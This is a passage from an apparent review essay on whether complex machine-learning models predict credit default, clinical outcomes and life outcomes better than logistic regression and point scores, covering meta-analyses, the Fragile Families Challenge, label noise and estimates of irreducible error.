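Sample size explains part of the disagreement. The mortgage network had five hidden layers of 140 to 200 nodes, or roughly 160,000 weights. The textbook formula for linear regression, with a noise variance of 0.2, implies that estimating that many parameters from 120 million loans would add less than 0.0003 to the Brier score. For the 10,000 loans in the FICO data, the formula gives 3.2, which is more than the worst possible Brier score. The formula is only a rough guide to neural networks, which analysts regularize heavily. Even so, a small lender may have too few records to learn a pattern that is easy to find in a national mortgage database.

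The quality of the simple baseline explains another part of the complex models' lead, but how much varies by data set. Using step functions in the simple model removed XGBoost's entire lead on the FICO data, but a scorecard with steps remained far behind on the Taiwan data. Adding explainable boosting machines and sparse additive models to a benchmark such as the one with 14 data sets would be the best way to find out which result is more typical. Until someone does this, the complex models' lead of three to five points over logistic regression is not a reliable estimate of their lead over a good simple model.

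Economic downturns complicate the comparison because they affect many borrowers at once. The AUC of conventional US credit scores is usually about 0.85, but it fell noticeably during the 2007–2009 crisis. Hand's argument about changing populations suggests that a complex model's small advantage would be among the first things to disappear in a downturn. The mortgage study suggests the opposite, because its data covered several economic cycles. The network could therefore learn how unemployment changes the effect of house prices, an interaction that matters most in a recession.

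Most of the other comparisons do not show whether simpler models predict better in a new economic period. Baesens and colleagues used cross-validation within each data set, which does not test how well a model predicts in a new period. For one data set, Koklev trained models on loans that the online lender Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018, but he compared only boosted trees with and without constraints and did not include a simpler model.

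## What does the evidence on clinical outcomes show?

Doctors have used logistic regression and point scores for decades, and medical researchers often compare them with newer methods. The best-known review of these comparisons found that machine learning performed no better on average once the reviewers excluded flawed studies. Later reviewers have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they disagreed about which models count as simple. Neural networks trained on whole health records have slightly outperformed logistic regression on the same records.

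### Seventy-one studies

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) looked for studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no clinical outcome. It excluded papers that introduced a new method and predictions from images, signals and other data with very many features. Of 927 articles, 71 qualified. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and only eight patients with the outcome for each predictor.

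The reviewers rated a comparison as low-risk only if it avoided five problems: a biased or unclear test procedure, different predictors for the two models, variable selection for only one model, different handling of numeric predictors, and a correction for rare outcomes in only one model. They measured machine learning's lead over logistic regression in logit(AUC), which is ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)). The last column below converts the average lead, with its 95% confidence interval, into the AUC machine learning would reach if logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75.

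| Comparisons | Number | Lead of machine learning in logit(AUC) | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |

The most common problem was the test procedure, which was biased or unclear in 48 of the 71 studies. For example, some researchers tuned their models or chose variables using all the data, including the test cases. This inflates the measured performance of flexible models most, because they overfit more easily.

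The review's average difference for low-risk comparisons is zero, but the interval around it is wide enough to include leads of the size that researchers have measured on larger data sets. CatBoost's lead over logistic regression in the credit benchmark with 14 data sets was 0.18 in logit(AUC), at the edge of the interval, and XGBoost's lead in Kentucky was well inside it.

Christodoulou and colleagues counted single classification trees as machine learning, and 30 of the studies used them. These trees did worse than the other machine-learning methods, so leaving them out would probably have raised the machine-learning average. The logistic regressions could also have been improved, since only seven studies checked whether a predictor had a curved effect and 63 did not mention interactions. With eight outcomes per predictor, a complex model had little chance of learning fine patterns, so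 small samples could explain the tie just as well as outcome noise could.

### Later reviews

Two reviews from 2025 reached opposite verdicts on similar patients, people whose narrowed heart arteries doctors had opened with a balloon or stent. Nayebirad and Hassanzadeh (2025) reviewed 59 studies and, where possible, compared the best machine-learning model in each study with its logistic regression or conventional risk score. The pooled AUCs were:

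| Outcome | Logistic regression or risk score | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Death over a year or more | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Bleeding in hospital | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Major cardiac events | 0.75 | 0.85 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the reviewers concluded that the methods were comparable. But leads of four to ten points are large compared with those in the recidivism studies. The test was also weak, because it compared the two pooled averages instead of averaging the difference within each study, which makes a consistent lead harder to detect.

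Machine learning's leads may be overstated. For each outcome, the reviewers judged at least 69% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and the machine-learning models often used more features. For deaths over a year or more, the lead was six points when the features differed and three when they were similar. But for deaths within a year, it was five points with different features and six with similar ones, so unequal features cannot explain the whole lead.

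*Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* (Yu, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies of heart-attack patients and concluded that machine learning was better, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.79 for conventional scores, mostly GRACE and TIMI. Yet six of the studies counted logistic regression among their machine-learning methods. In one of these it was the only one, and in another it beat random forests and XGBoost. The review therefore mostly compares models fitted to local patients against older scores developed elsewhere, a problem it shares with the studies of COMPAS. The highest AUC, 0.99, came from a CatBoost model developed with 656 patients at a single hospital.

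A fairer design compares the best model of each kind. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) did this in a review of 90 studies of routine clinical data from pregnancies. Machine learning was not significantly better at predicting preterm birth (p = 0.07) or babies small for their gestational age (p = 0.31), but it was better at predicting stillbirth (p = 0.03). Almost all the studies were at high risk of bias. A p-value of 0.07 is also weak evidence that the two kinds of model predict equally well, and with three tests, one result at 0.03 is only modest evidence of a difference.

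Reviews of other conditions also give mixed results. For obesity, *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* reports pooled AUCs of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for machine learning. For predicting which stroke patients will recover poorly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reports average AUCs of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine-learning results ranged more widely, from 0.65 to 0.98 compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for regression, which the reviewers attribute to small samples and overfitting. For leaks after stomach-cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reports a higher average for machine learning, 0.846 against 0.775 for regression. These averages come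 from only two machine-learning studies and four regression studies, with different patients.

Many cancer studies predict how long patients survive, and the standard simple method is Cox regression, a linear model for the time until an event. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* reports that machine learning predicted survival better for every cancer except cervical cancer. But the reviewed studies did not consistently compare machine learning with conventional models, and the review counted penalized Cox regression as machine learning, a method used in 71 of the 196 studies. *A large-scale neutral comparison study of survival models on low-dimensional data* compared competing methods on the same data sets, which each had few features, and found none significantly better than Cox regression.

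### Logistic regression is not always simple

When logistic regression predicts as well as machine learning, the result supports simple models only if the regression itself is simple. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that logistic regression relies on experts to choose the predictors and to identify curved effects and interactions, much of which machine learning does automatically. If an expert gives each of ten predictors a curve with four weights and adds one weight for every pair of predictors, the model has 85 weights. It is still a logistic regression, but it is larger than many of the additive models in this debate.

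In *Don't dismiss logistic regression*, Levy and O'Malley (2020) argue for extracting important interactions and adding them to the regression. This can make the comparison with machine learning fairer, but it also makes the simple model more complex.

A regression model doesn't always need an expert to specify the shape of nonlinear relationships. In *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, the statistician Frank Harrell praises a logistic regression by Horne and colleagues that used only common laboratory tests. They divided each test's values into fifths, which let the model fit a step function with five levels for each test. The model predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.87 in a mixed group of inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients. Harrell thinks using fifths put the model at a disadvantage because it discards differences within each fifth.

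Hu and colleagues argue that logistic regression tends to have an advantage on tabular clinical datasets because they are small and noisy, with few predictors and mostly linear effects. By noise they mean errors, missing values and inconsistent measurement, not outcome noise. They also cite a finding that random forests may need more than 20 times as many outcomes per predictor as logistic regression. But even logistic models are often short of data, and in a 2023 review they cite, 73% of clinical ones had samples below the recommended minimum.

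### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reused records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients from a 1990s project. Neural networks had predicted deaths best in that project, but its researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. Another method, which learned readable rules from the same records, had produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

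The pattern was real, but it was misleading because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk to below the average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could identify it from the network's weights.

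Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with some pairwise interaction terms, like an EBM. The asthma effect appeared as a separate term that doctors could see and remove. The model's AUC for predicting death was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosting, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for plain logistic regression. For predicting readmission within 30 days, the additive model and boosting both reached an AUC of 0.78, and logistic regression reached 0.75. Each term in the additive model for readmission could be read separately, but the model had almost 4,000 features.

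Measuring accuracy on past records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma term helps predict who died under the care patients actually received. Removing the term could therefore lower the AUC while making the model safer to use.

### Seizures in intensive care

Doctors use 2HELPS2B, the six-item score that came from RiskSLIM, to decide how long to record a patient's brain activity. In a 2020 validation study, Struck and colleagues recommended stopping after a one-hour screening recording if the score is 0, continuing for 12 hours if it is 1, and continuing for at least 24 hours if it is 2 or more. A doctor can add up the points at the bedside and see which finding raised the risk.

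The score shows that a few well-chosen findings can be combined with simple arithmetic, but a specialist must first do the difficult work of recognizing epileptiform discharges and rhythmic patterns in the recording.

### Death in intensive care

Zhu and colleagues tested point scores on a much larger scale. They extended FasterRisk so that an analyst can limit the number of variables as well as the number of steps, and can require a risk to move in only one direction as a measurement rises. They trained this program, GroupFasterRisk, on 30,238 patients in a database called MIMIC-III and tested the scores again on eICU, a separate collection from other hospitals. The AUCs for death in hospital were:

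| Score | Variables | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | | 0.873 |

OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE are established intensive-care scores. The MIMIC-III dataset lacks the information needed to calculate APACHE IVa, but on the eICU dataset, the 15-variable score achieved 96% of APACHE IVa's improvement over chance with about a tenth as many variables.

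The 15-variable score fits on a page. A patient gets 11 points for being 78 years old and nine for being on a ventilator. A total of 50 points means a 13% risk of death, and 67 points means 50%. The score's predicted risks were also more accurate than APACHE IVa's. Among women in eICU, the number of deaths was almost exactly what the 15-variable score predicted, but only 80% of what APACHE IVa predicted. Recalibrating APACHE could correct much of that error.

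Most of these results compare old scores with new ones, but Zhu and colleagues also compared GroupFasterRisk with standard machine-learning methods, using all 49 variables in their MIMIC-III data. They describe its accuracy as comparable to that of the black-box models, though random forests had the highest AUC. The forests used about a million splits, while the point scores had at most 82 parameters. The EBM and penalized logistic regression had about a thousand parameters each, so neither was a small model here.

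Using 40 variables instead of 10 raised the AUC by 4.5 points on MIMIC-III and 2.0 on eICU, though adding variables beyond about 30 helped little. AutoScore, another program for making point scores, produced models with around 100 parameters that were substantially less accurate.

### Whole health records

A hospital's electronic record contains far more than 49 variables. It lists every test, drug, diagnosis and note, with times. In *Scalable and Accurate Deep Learning with Electronic Health Records*, Rajkomar and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on such records from about 216,000 hospital stays at two American medical centers. They compared the networks with short conventional models and, in a supplement, with logistic regression on a much wider set of features from the record. The AUCs at one of the centers were:

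| Outcome | Short conventional model | Logistic regression, wide set of features | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Stay of at least a week | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The networks beat the short models by 7 to 10 points but beat the fuller logistic regression by only one or two, so most of the apparent gain from deep learning came from using more of the record. This also limits the case for short scores, because the short models missed information that a larger linear model could use.

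Part of that information may reflect what doctors already believe. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) describes deep-learning models trained only on administrative data and on actions that clinicians had started. Using charges from the first day in hospital, but no test results or vital signs, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89 and readmission with an AUC of 0.71. An order for an intensive treatment indicates that a doctor is worried, so a model that uses such orders, whether deep learning or logistic regression, may predict well without giving the doctor any new information.

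More recent models treat a medical history as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. In *Learning the Natural History of Human Disease with Generative Transformers*, Shmatko and colleagues (2025) trained one, Delphi-2M, on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. It predicts more than 1,000 diseases, with an average AUC of about 0.76, falling to about 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. For diabetes, a single blood test, HbA1c, predicted better than the model. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months, so it contains information about developing diabetes that past diagnoses lack.

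### Diagnosis and prognosis

Rudin and colleagues list healthcare with parole and lending as a field with uncertain outcomes, but medical prediction includes both diagnosis and prognosis. Diagnosis concerns facts that are largely settled already, such as whether an artery is blocked when the patient arrives. In prognosis, the outcome may depend on future infections, accidents and treatment decisions. If outcome noise is the main reason that simple models match complex ones, complex models should outperform simple ones most in diagnosis and least in long-term prognosis.

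*Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reviews models for diagnosing a blocked coronary artery. Across 12 studies with 89,143 patients, machine learning outperformed traditional approaches by an average of nine AUC points. The traditional approaches were mostly established scores, including the Framingham score, designed to predict future heart disease. In two of the 12 studies, the machine-learning model was a logistic regression.

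Guo and colleagues also pooled the results for each method, which allows a more relevant comparison. The next table lists these pooled results with results for prognosis. Its last column gives the simpler model's improvement over an AUC of 0.5 as a share of the complex model's improvement.

| Prediction | Simpler model | Complex model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery now (Guo and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 88% |
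| Death within a year of a heart procedure (Nayebirad and Hassanzadeh) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 85% |
| Death over a year or more (Nayebirad and Hassanzadeh) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 85% |
| Death in hospital (Rajkomar and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 96% |
| Readmission within 30 days (Rajkomar and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 93% |

The lead is four points for diagnosis and five or six for death after a heart procedure, which is not the expected order. It falls only from six points to five when the period lengthens, so it does not clearly depend on the time horizon either. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the figures for blocked arteries come from different sets of studies for logistic regression and XGBoost, and some of the simpler models for heart procedures were old risk scores.

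The two rows for heart procedures fit one part of the theory, that uniform outcome noise should leave the simpler model's share unchanged. The share is 85% in both rows. Two pooled estimates from different studies are too few to confirm this, especially as the lead over the longer period was only three points when the models had similar features.

A more basic problem is that diagnosis isn't always less noisy than prognosis. Two 60-year-old men with the same chest pain can differ in whether they have a blocked artery, and no model can tell them apart without a scan. Death in the next few days, however, often follows from organ failure that doctors have already measured. Logistic regression had a pooled AUC of 0.78 for diagnosing a blocked artery, lower than the 0.93 that Rajkomar and colleagues' logistic regression had for predicting death.

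*EHRSHOT* (Wornow et al., 2023) compared a foundation model with a baseline of boosted trees on two kinds of task, using health records from the same patients. Wornow and colleagues had pretrained the foundation model on the records of about 2.5 million patients, while the boosted trees used counts of the events in each patient's record. For laboratory results that were about to come back, such as whether a patient's sodium was low, the foundation model had an average AUC of 0.83 and the boosted trees had 0.73. For new diagnoses over the following year, the foundation model had an average AUC of 0.71 and the boosted trees had 0.72.

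Outcome noise would produce this pattern, in which the pretrained model has a large lead in predicting the patient's present state and none in predicting the coming year. But the pattern may also arise because the order and timing of events, which simple counts largely ignore, matter more for predicting a blood test repeated daily than a disease that develops slowly. And because the baseline was also a complex model, the result is evidence about the benefit of pretraining on sequences more than the benefit of a complex model over a point score.

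## Is the noise in the world or in the data?

Outcome noise depends on which features someone has recorded. To a person who knows only that a coin is in the air, heads and tails are equally likely, but someone who measured its speed and spin precisely enough could calculate how it will land. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compares predicting whether a stock will rise or fall from past returns with predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the sun and planets. Being right 55% of the time would be a striking success in the first case and a very poor result in the second, because past returns are only a small part of what may affect a stock price, while the masses and positions include nearly everything that affects the Earth's movement.

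When simple and complex models predict arrests or defaults with the same modest accuracy, the cause could be that people's lives are hard to predict or that the records are poor. The difference matters to a court or lender because better data can correct poor records, even when switching to a better algorithm doesn't help.

### Four sources of noise

Some noise comes from events after the forecast, such as an employer closing or a borrower falling ill. Nobody can record these events in advance. A lender can reduce this noise only by forecasting over a shorter period or updating the forecast as events happen.

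Unmeasured features are facts that someone could have recorded but did not. Suppose a group of parolees with identical records has a 40% risk of a new arrest. The half with stable housing have a 10% risk and the other half have a 70% risk, but housing isn't in their records. The best guess is that nobody will be arrested, which is wrong for 40% of them. If the records included housing, the best guesses would be wrong for only 20%, which no algorithm could achieve using the original records.

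Badly measured features give only part of that improvement. If the housing entry is wrong for one person in five, people listed as housed have a risk of 22% and those listed as not housed have a risk of 58%. The best predictions are then wrong for 32% of people, so the errors remove 12 of the 20 percentage points of accuracy that correct housing data would have added.

The remaining source of noise is the recorded outcome, which may be wrong or may measure a proxy, such as arrests instead of crimes. Random errors in that record make every model look less accurate than it is. Systematic errors are worse, because a better algorithm may learn to predict the errors too.

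The claim that better data might improve predictions but better algorithms cannot is most accurate when the errors come from unmeasured or badly measured features. Neither better data nor better algorithms would help much with chance events that happen after the prediction. The claim also assumes that existing algorithms have already found every useful pattern in the records, which is hard to establish.

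### The Fragile Families Challenge

A contest at Princeton tested how far an unusually detailed record could improve predictions. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from 160 teams. The data came from a study of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. The teams received 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, drawn from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They also received outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

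The six outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken job training. Salganik and colleagues scored predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average.

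The organizers also fitted a linear or logistic regression with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, predicted only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many other entries did worse.

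This is a clear case of a very small model nearly matching complex ones. But the teams had about six variables for every family with a known outcome, so a complex model had little chance of learning which variables mattered. Some outcomes were also rare. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. Predicting a 6% risk for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.056, and a model with an R² of 0.05 lowers it only to 0.054.

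The sociologist Sara McLanahan said in a news brief from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

### Interviews with forty families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the contest's best model had predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's actual or predicted grades.

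Some of the surprises came from later events. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella's schoolwork suffered. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and that term worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs.

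Other surprises involved facts that the survey had missed or measured too coarsely. Lola's predicted average was 3.04, but her actual average was 3.75. When she was young, an elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. Hennessey's predicted average was 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25. At age nine, she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

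Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The missing information differed from family to family, so collecting it would require many more variables.

The interviews cannot show how much of the error came from each source, because the families already knew how the children had done, and people can usually explain an outcome afterwards. Other children whose fathers died may have kept their grades up. Charles's case also fits more than one category. His basement term was a later event, but a grade average covering several years would have been less sensitive to it, so part of the noise came from the choice of outcome.

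Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same record. It is the only error that adding cases reduces. Adding features reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the model has more to estimate. For example, a linear model with 1,000 features and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 weights, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand families. The low scores in the contest could therefore reflect both kinds of error, which the contest did not measure separately.

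### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Most recidivism data sets count new arrests or charges. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. Their study in Catalonia instead counted returns to prison for new crimes, which are harder to identify. They used a program to assign the labels. Specialists in sentence enforcement checked random samples and explained the mistakes, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until its labels fully matched the specialists' labels.

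Using a proxy, such as arrest in place of crime, can make a model look better than it is. Suppose that 40% of parolees in each of two neighborhoods of equal size commit a new crime, but the police arrest 30% of offenders in one and 60% in the other. The arrest rates are then 12% and 24%. A model that ranks people by neighborhood has an AUC of 0.60 for predicting arrest but only 0.50, no better than chance, for predicting crime. If policing depends on a complicated combination of features, a complex model may predict arrests better than a simple one without predicting crime any better.

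Boner and colleagues list subjective judgments, clerical errors and systematic biases among the sources of label noise, but systematic biases do not fit the uniform label flips in their main theorem. Semenova and colleagues cite reports that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real data sets are wrong, but those figures do not measure outcome noise.

### People whose outcomes nobody observes

Data on pretrial crime and loan default have the problem of selective labels, because a court can observe whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases him, and a lender can observe default only if it grants a loan.

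Selective data can make outcomes look more predictable than they are. Suppose the parolees in the housing example are instead defendants seeking bail, with the same risks. The judge learns about their housing in court and releases only those with stable housing. Among those released, 10% are arrested again, so predicting no rearrest appears to be right for 90% of people with this record. If the judge released everyone, that prediction would be right for only 60%. A simple model and a complex one would both learn the 10% figure, and comparing them on released defendants would not reveal the mistake.

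Lundberg and colleagues cite a calculation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges with a machine-learning model for bail decisions could reduce detention by 40% without increasing crime. Any such calculation depends on an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson used credit reports to follow mortgage applicants, including those who were rejected. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or credit card, so the researchers could check whether a rejected applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt within two years. Among people who did get a mortgage, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default.

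They also used the timing of bank examinations. US regulators examine whether banks meet the credit needs of their whole community, and banks lend more readily just before an examination. The extra borrowers resemble applicants whom a bank would normally narrowly reject, so their repayments provide evidence about that group. The method provides less evidence about applicants whom no bank would ever accept.

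### Noisier credit files

Blattner and Nelson used these methods to study why a widely used credit score predicts default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants. One possible reason was that a single formula fitted to everyone worked poorly for these groups. To test this, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on about 365,000 mortgage applicants. Fitting a separate model to each group, or giving the groups equal weight, hardly changed the gap in accuracy.

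Differences in credit files explained more of the gap. The score's AUC was 0.054 lower for minority applicants than for others, and these differences accounted for 0.025 of that. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have defaulted before, which made later defaults harder to predict.

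The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest two explanations. One is that some lenders, such as payday lenders, may not report missed payments to the main credit bureaus. That would be a problem with the data, but adding payday-loan records did not narrow the gap. The other is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, so their first default is harder to predict from any credit file. That noise would come from later events, although information about a person's job or savings might reduce it.

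A thin file can also lead lenders to reject an applicant, who then has less chance to build a credit history, so the next score is noisy too. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approval rates.

Bank-account data are an obvious way to add information. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested this for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They predicted default on new credit accounts from credit files alone and from credit files combined with records of money going into and out of people's bank accounts ("cash flow"). The AUCs were:

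| Borrowers | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with cash flow | XGBoost | XGBoost with cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8653 | 0.8682 | 0.8831 | 0.8854 |
| Low to moderate income | 0.8180 | 0.8215 | 0.8425 | 0.8489 |
| Higher income | 0.8665 | 0.8700 | 0.8838 | 0.8856 |
| Black or Hispanic | 0.8459 | 0.8482 | 0.8709 | 0.8744 |
| White | 0.8704 | 0.8740 | 0.8851 | 0.8863 |

Adding cash-flow data to the logistic regression raised the AUC by only 0.3 points and did not narrow the gap between income or racial groups. Switching to XGBoost raised the AUC by 1.8 points and narrowed the racial gap from 2.5 points to 1.4. In this study, changing the algorithm helped more than adding data, which we would not expect if the regression had already reached the noise floor. The comparison was fairer to the regression than many, because the researchers had transformed features by hand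 so that it could fit curved effects. But XGBoost could use every eligible feature, while the regression used only a selection, so some of XGBoost's gain may come from the extra features.

Cash-flow data alone gave AUCs of 0.78 with logistic regression and 0.80 with XGBoost, so most of their information must have overlapped with the credit file. Adding them helped more for people with no serious past delinquency, the group in which Blattner and Nelson found the unexplained gap. For this group, they raised the logistic regression's AUC from 0.833 to 0.846.

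The people most likely to benefit from cash-flow data were nearly absent from the sample. Only about 2,000 consumers had no conventional credit score, and about 3,000 had a score but no more than two accounts. Zhao and Cochran considered these groups too small to give reliable results. In a separate study of small businesses, FinRegLab found that cash-flow data were particularly helpful for judging young companies and owners short of money. It is not yet known whether the data would help as much in judging consumers with thin credit files.

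### Estimating the ceiling

Fudenberg and colleagues measure how close a model comes to the best possible accuracy with a ratio they call completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model's error)/(naive error − irreducible error)

Suppose that always guessing "no" is wrong for 40% of people, the irreducible error is 27%, and a model is wrong for 30%. The model's completeness is (40 − 30)/(40 − 27), or 77%.

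A lookup table estimates the irreducible error by finding the best prediction for each distinct record. In one experiment, people tried to imitate random coin tosses, and the best model tested was only 24% complete. In another, people said how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a gamble. The leading psychological theory made large errors but was 95% complete, so a better theory using the same features could barely improve the predictions. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several other experiments in which economic models were nearly complete.

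A model's completeness is its improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement. Using the improvement of the best available algorithm, XGBoost, as the benchmark instead can overstate completeness because, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out, an algorithm's accuracy is only a lower limit on the best possible accuracy. A simple model that achieves 96% of XGBoost's improvement may therefore be much less than 96% complete.

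Lookup tables work in these experiments because many people face the same gamble, or because there are few distinct records. Seven coin tosses, for example, have only 128 possible sequences. FICO's credit data, however, has 23 features. Even if each had only two values, there would be more than eight million possible records for about 10,000 borrowers.

With few people per record, the estimate of irreducible error can be too low or too high. If everyone has a true risk of 40%, the irreducible error is 40%. If the table has three people for each record, predicting the more common outcome for each record is wrong, on average, for only 24% of the people in the table but for 47% of new people.

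Pairs of people with the same record can give a better estimate of the lowest possible Brier score. If both people in a pair have the same risk *p*, and chance affects them independently, their outcomes differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Half of that, *p*(1 − *p*), is the expected Brier score from predicting the true risk. If outcomes differ in 36% of 1,000 pairs, for example, the estimated minimum is 0.18, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.015. In the credit benchmark with 14 data sets, the average Brier scores of CatBoost and logistic regression differed by 0.011, so this estimate would be too imprecise to show how much of such a gap remained above the minimum.

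Analysts usually have to use pairs with similar rather than identical records, so they overestimate the floor. If the true risks of the two people in a pair differ by 20 percentage points, the estimate is too high by 0.2²/2, or 0.02.

Repeated outcomes for the same person could help separate unmeasured features from chance. If outcomes differ between two people with identical records 36% of the time, but between two periods for the same person only 24% of the time, the floor falls from 0.18 to 0.12. The difference of 0.06 would reflect lasting facts about people that the record lacks. But this assumes that the first outcome doesn't affect the second. That assumption often fails in these fields, because an arrested parolee may go to prison and a borrower who defaults may lose access to credit.

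### When every model does equally badly

In the Fragile Families Challenge, even the two most different entries for each outcome were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. These results don't show that the remaining error was chance.

The models could have agreed because they all lacked the same information. No team had a variable for Lola's neighbor, so any method could have underestimated her grades. They could also have agreed because they all had too few cases. Suppose an outcome depends entirely on whether a person has an odd number of ten particular features, among thousands of others. With 2,000 records, boosted trees, forests and ordinary neural networks would probably all do no better than chance.

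Every team made its largest errors on the same families, which is also unsurprising. If a family has a 6% risk of eviction and is evicted, even a forecast of exactly 6% has a squared error of 0.94², or 0.88. Rare events would therefore produce large errors whether the forecasts were poor or as good as possible.

Two models can perform almost equally well without reaching the best performance the data allow, as two examples from credit data show. In the benchmark with 14 data sets, CatBoost and the best conventional neural network were almost tied, but a tabular foundation model did better on the same records. In Zhao and Cochran's data, a commercial credit score and their logistic regression were almost tied at 0.866 and 0.865, but XGBoost reached 0.883.

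New features can also come from material that analysts had not turned into variables. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognition and education, and did about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. An analyst with only survey answers would have counted anything the essays added as noise.

The evidence for a ceiling would be stronger if accuracy stopped rising as the number of cases grew, very different methods still tied at that point, and matched pairs implied a similar limit. Even then, the ceiling would apply only to predictions from the recorded features.

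Rudin's argument does not depend on whether the noise comes from luck or from poor records. But a fuller record might contain interactions that a small model would miss, so a simple model that matches a complex one on today's data might not match it on better data. Zhao and Cochran's results are one small test of this. Adding cash-flow data barely changed XGBoost's lead over logistic regression, which went from 1.8 points to 1.7.

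## When do complex models predict better?

Rudin calls a prediction problem noisy if the features do not fully determine the outcome. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is not noisy, because the image determines whether a chair is there. She argues that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language because those problems are not noisy, but that these networks have achieved little on many noisy problems. She considers the two kinds of problem different enough to be separate subfields of machine learning.

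Low noise leaves room for a complex model to predict better than a simple one, but whether it does depends on other things too. Handwritten digits are nearly noiseless, but almost every method classifies them accurately, so 
complex models have little advantage. Complex models still clearly outperformed logistic regression in the large loan studies, even though loan default is noisy.

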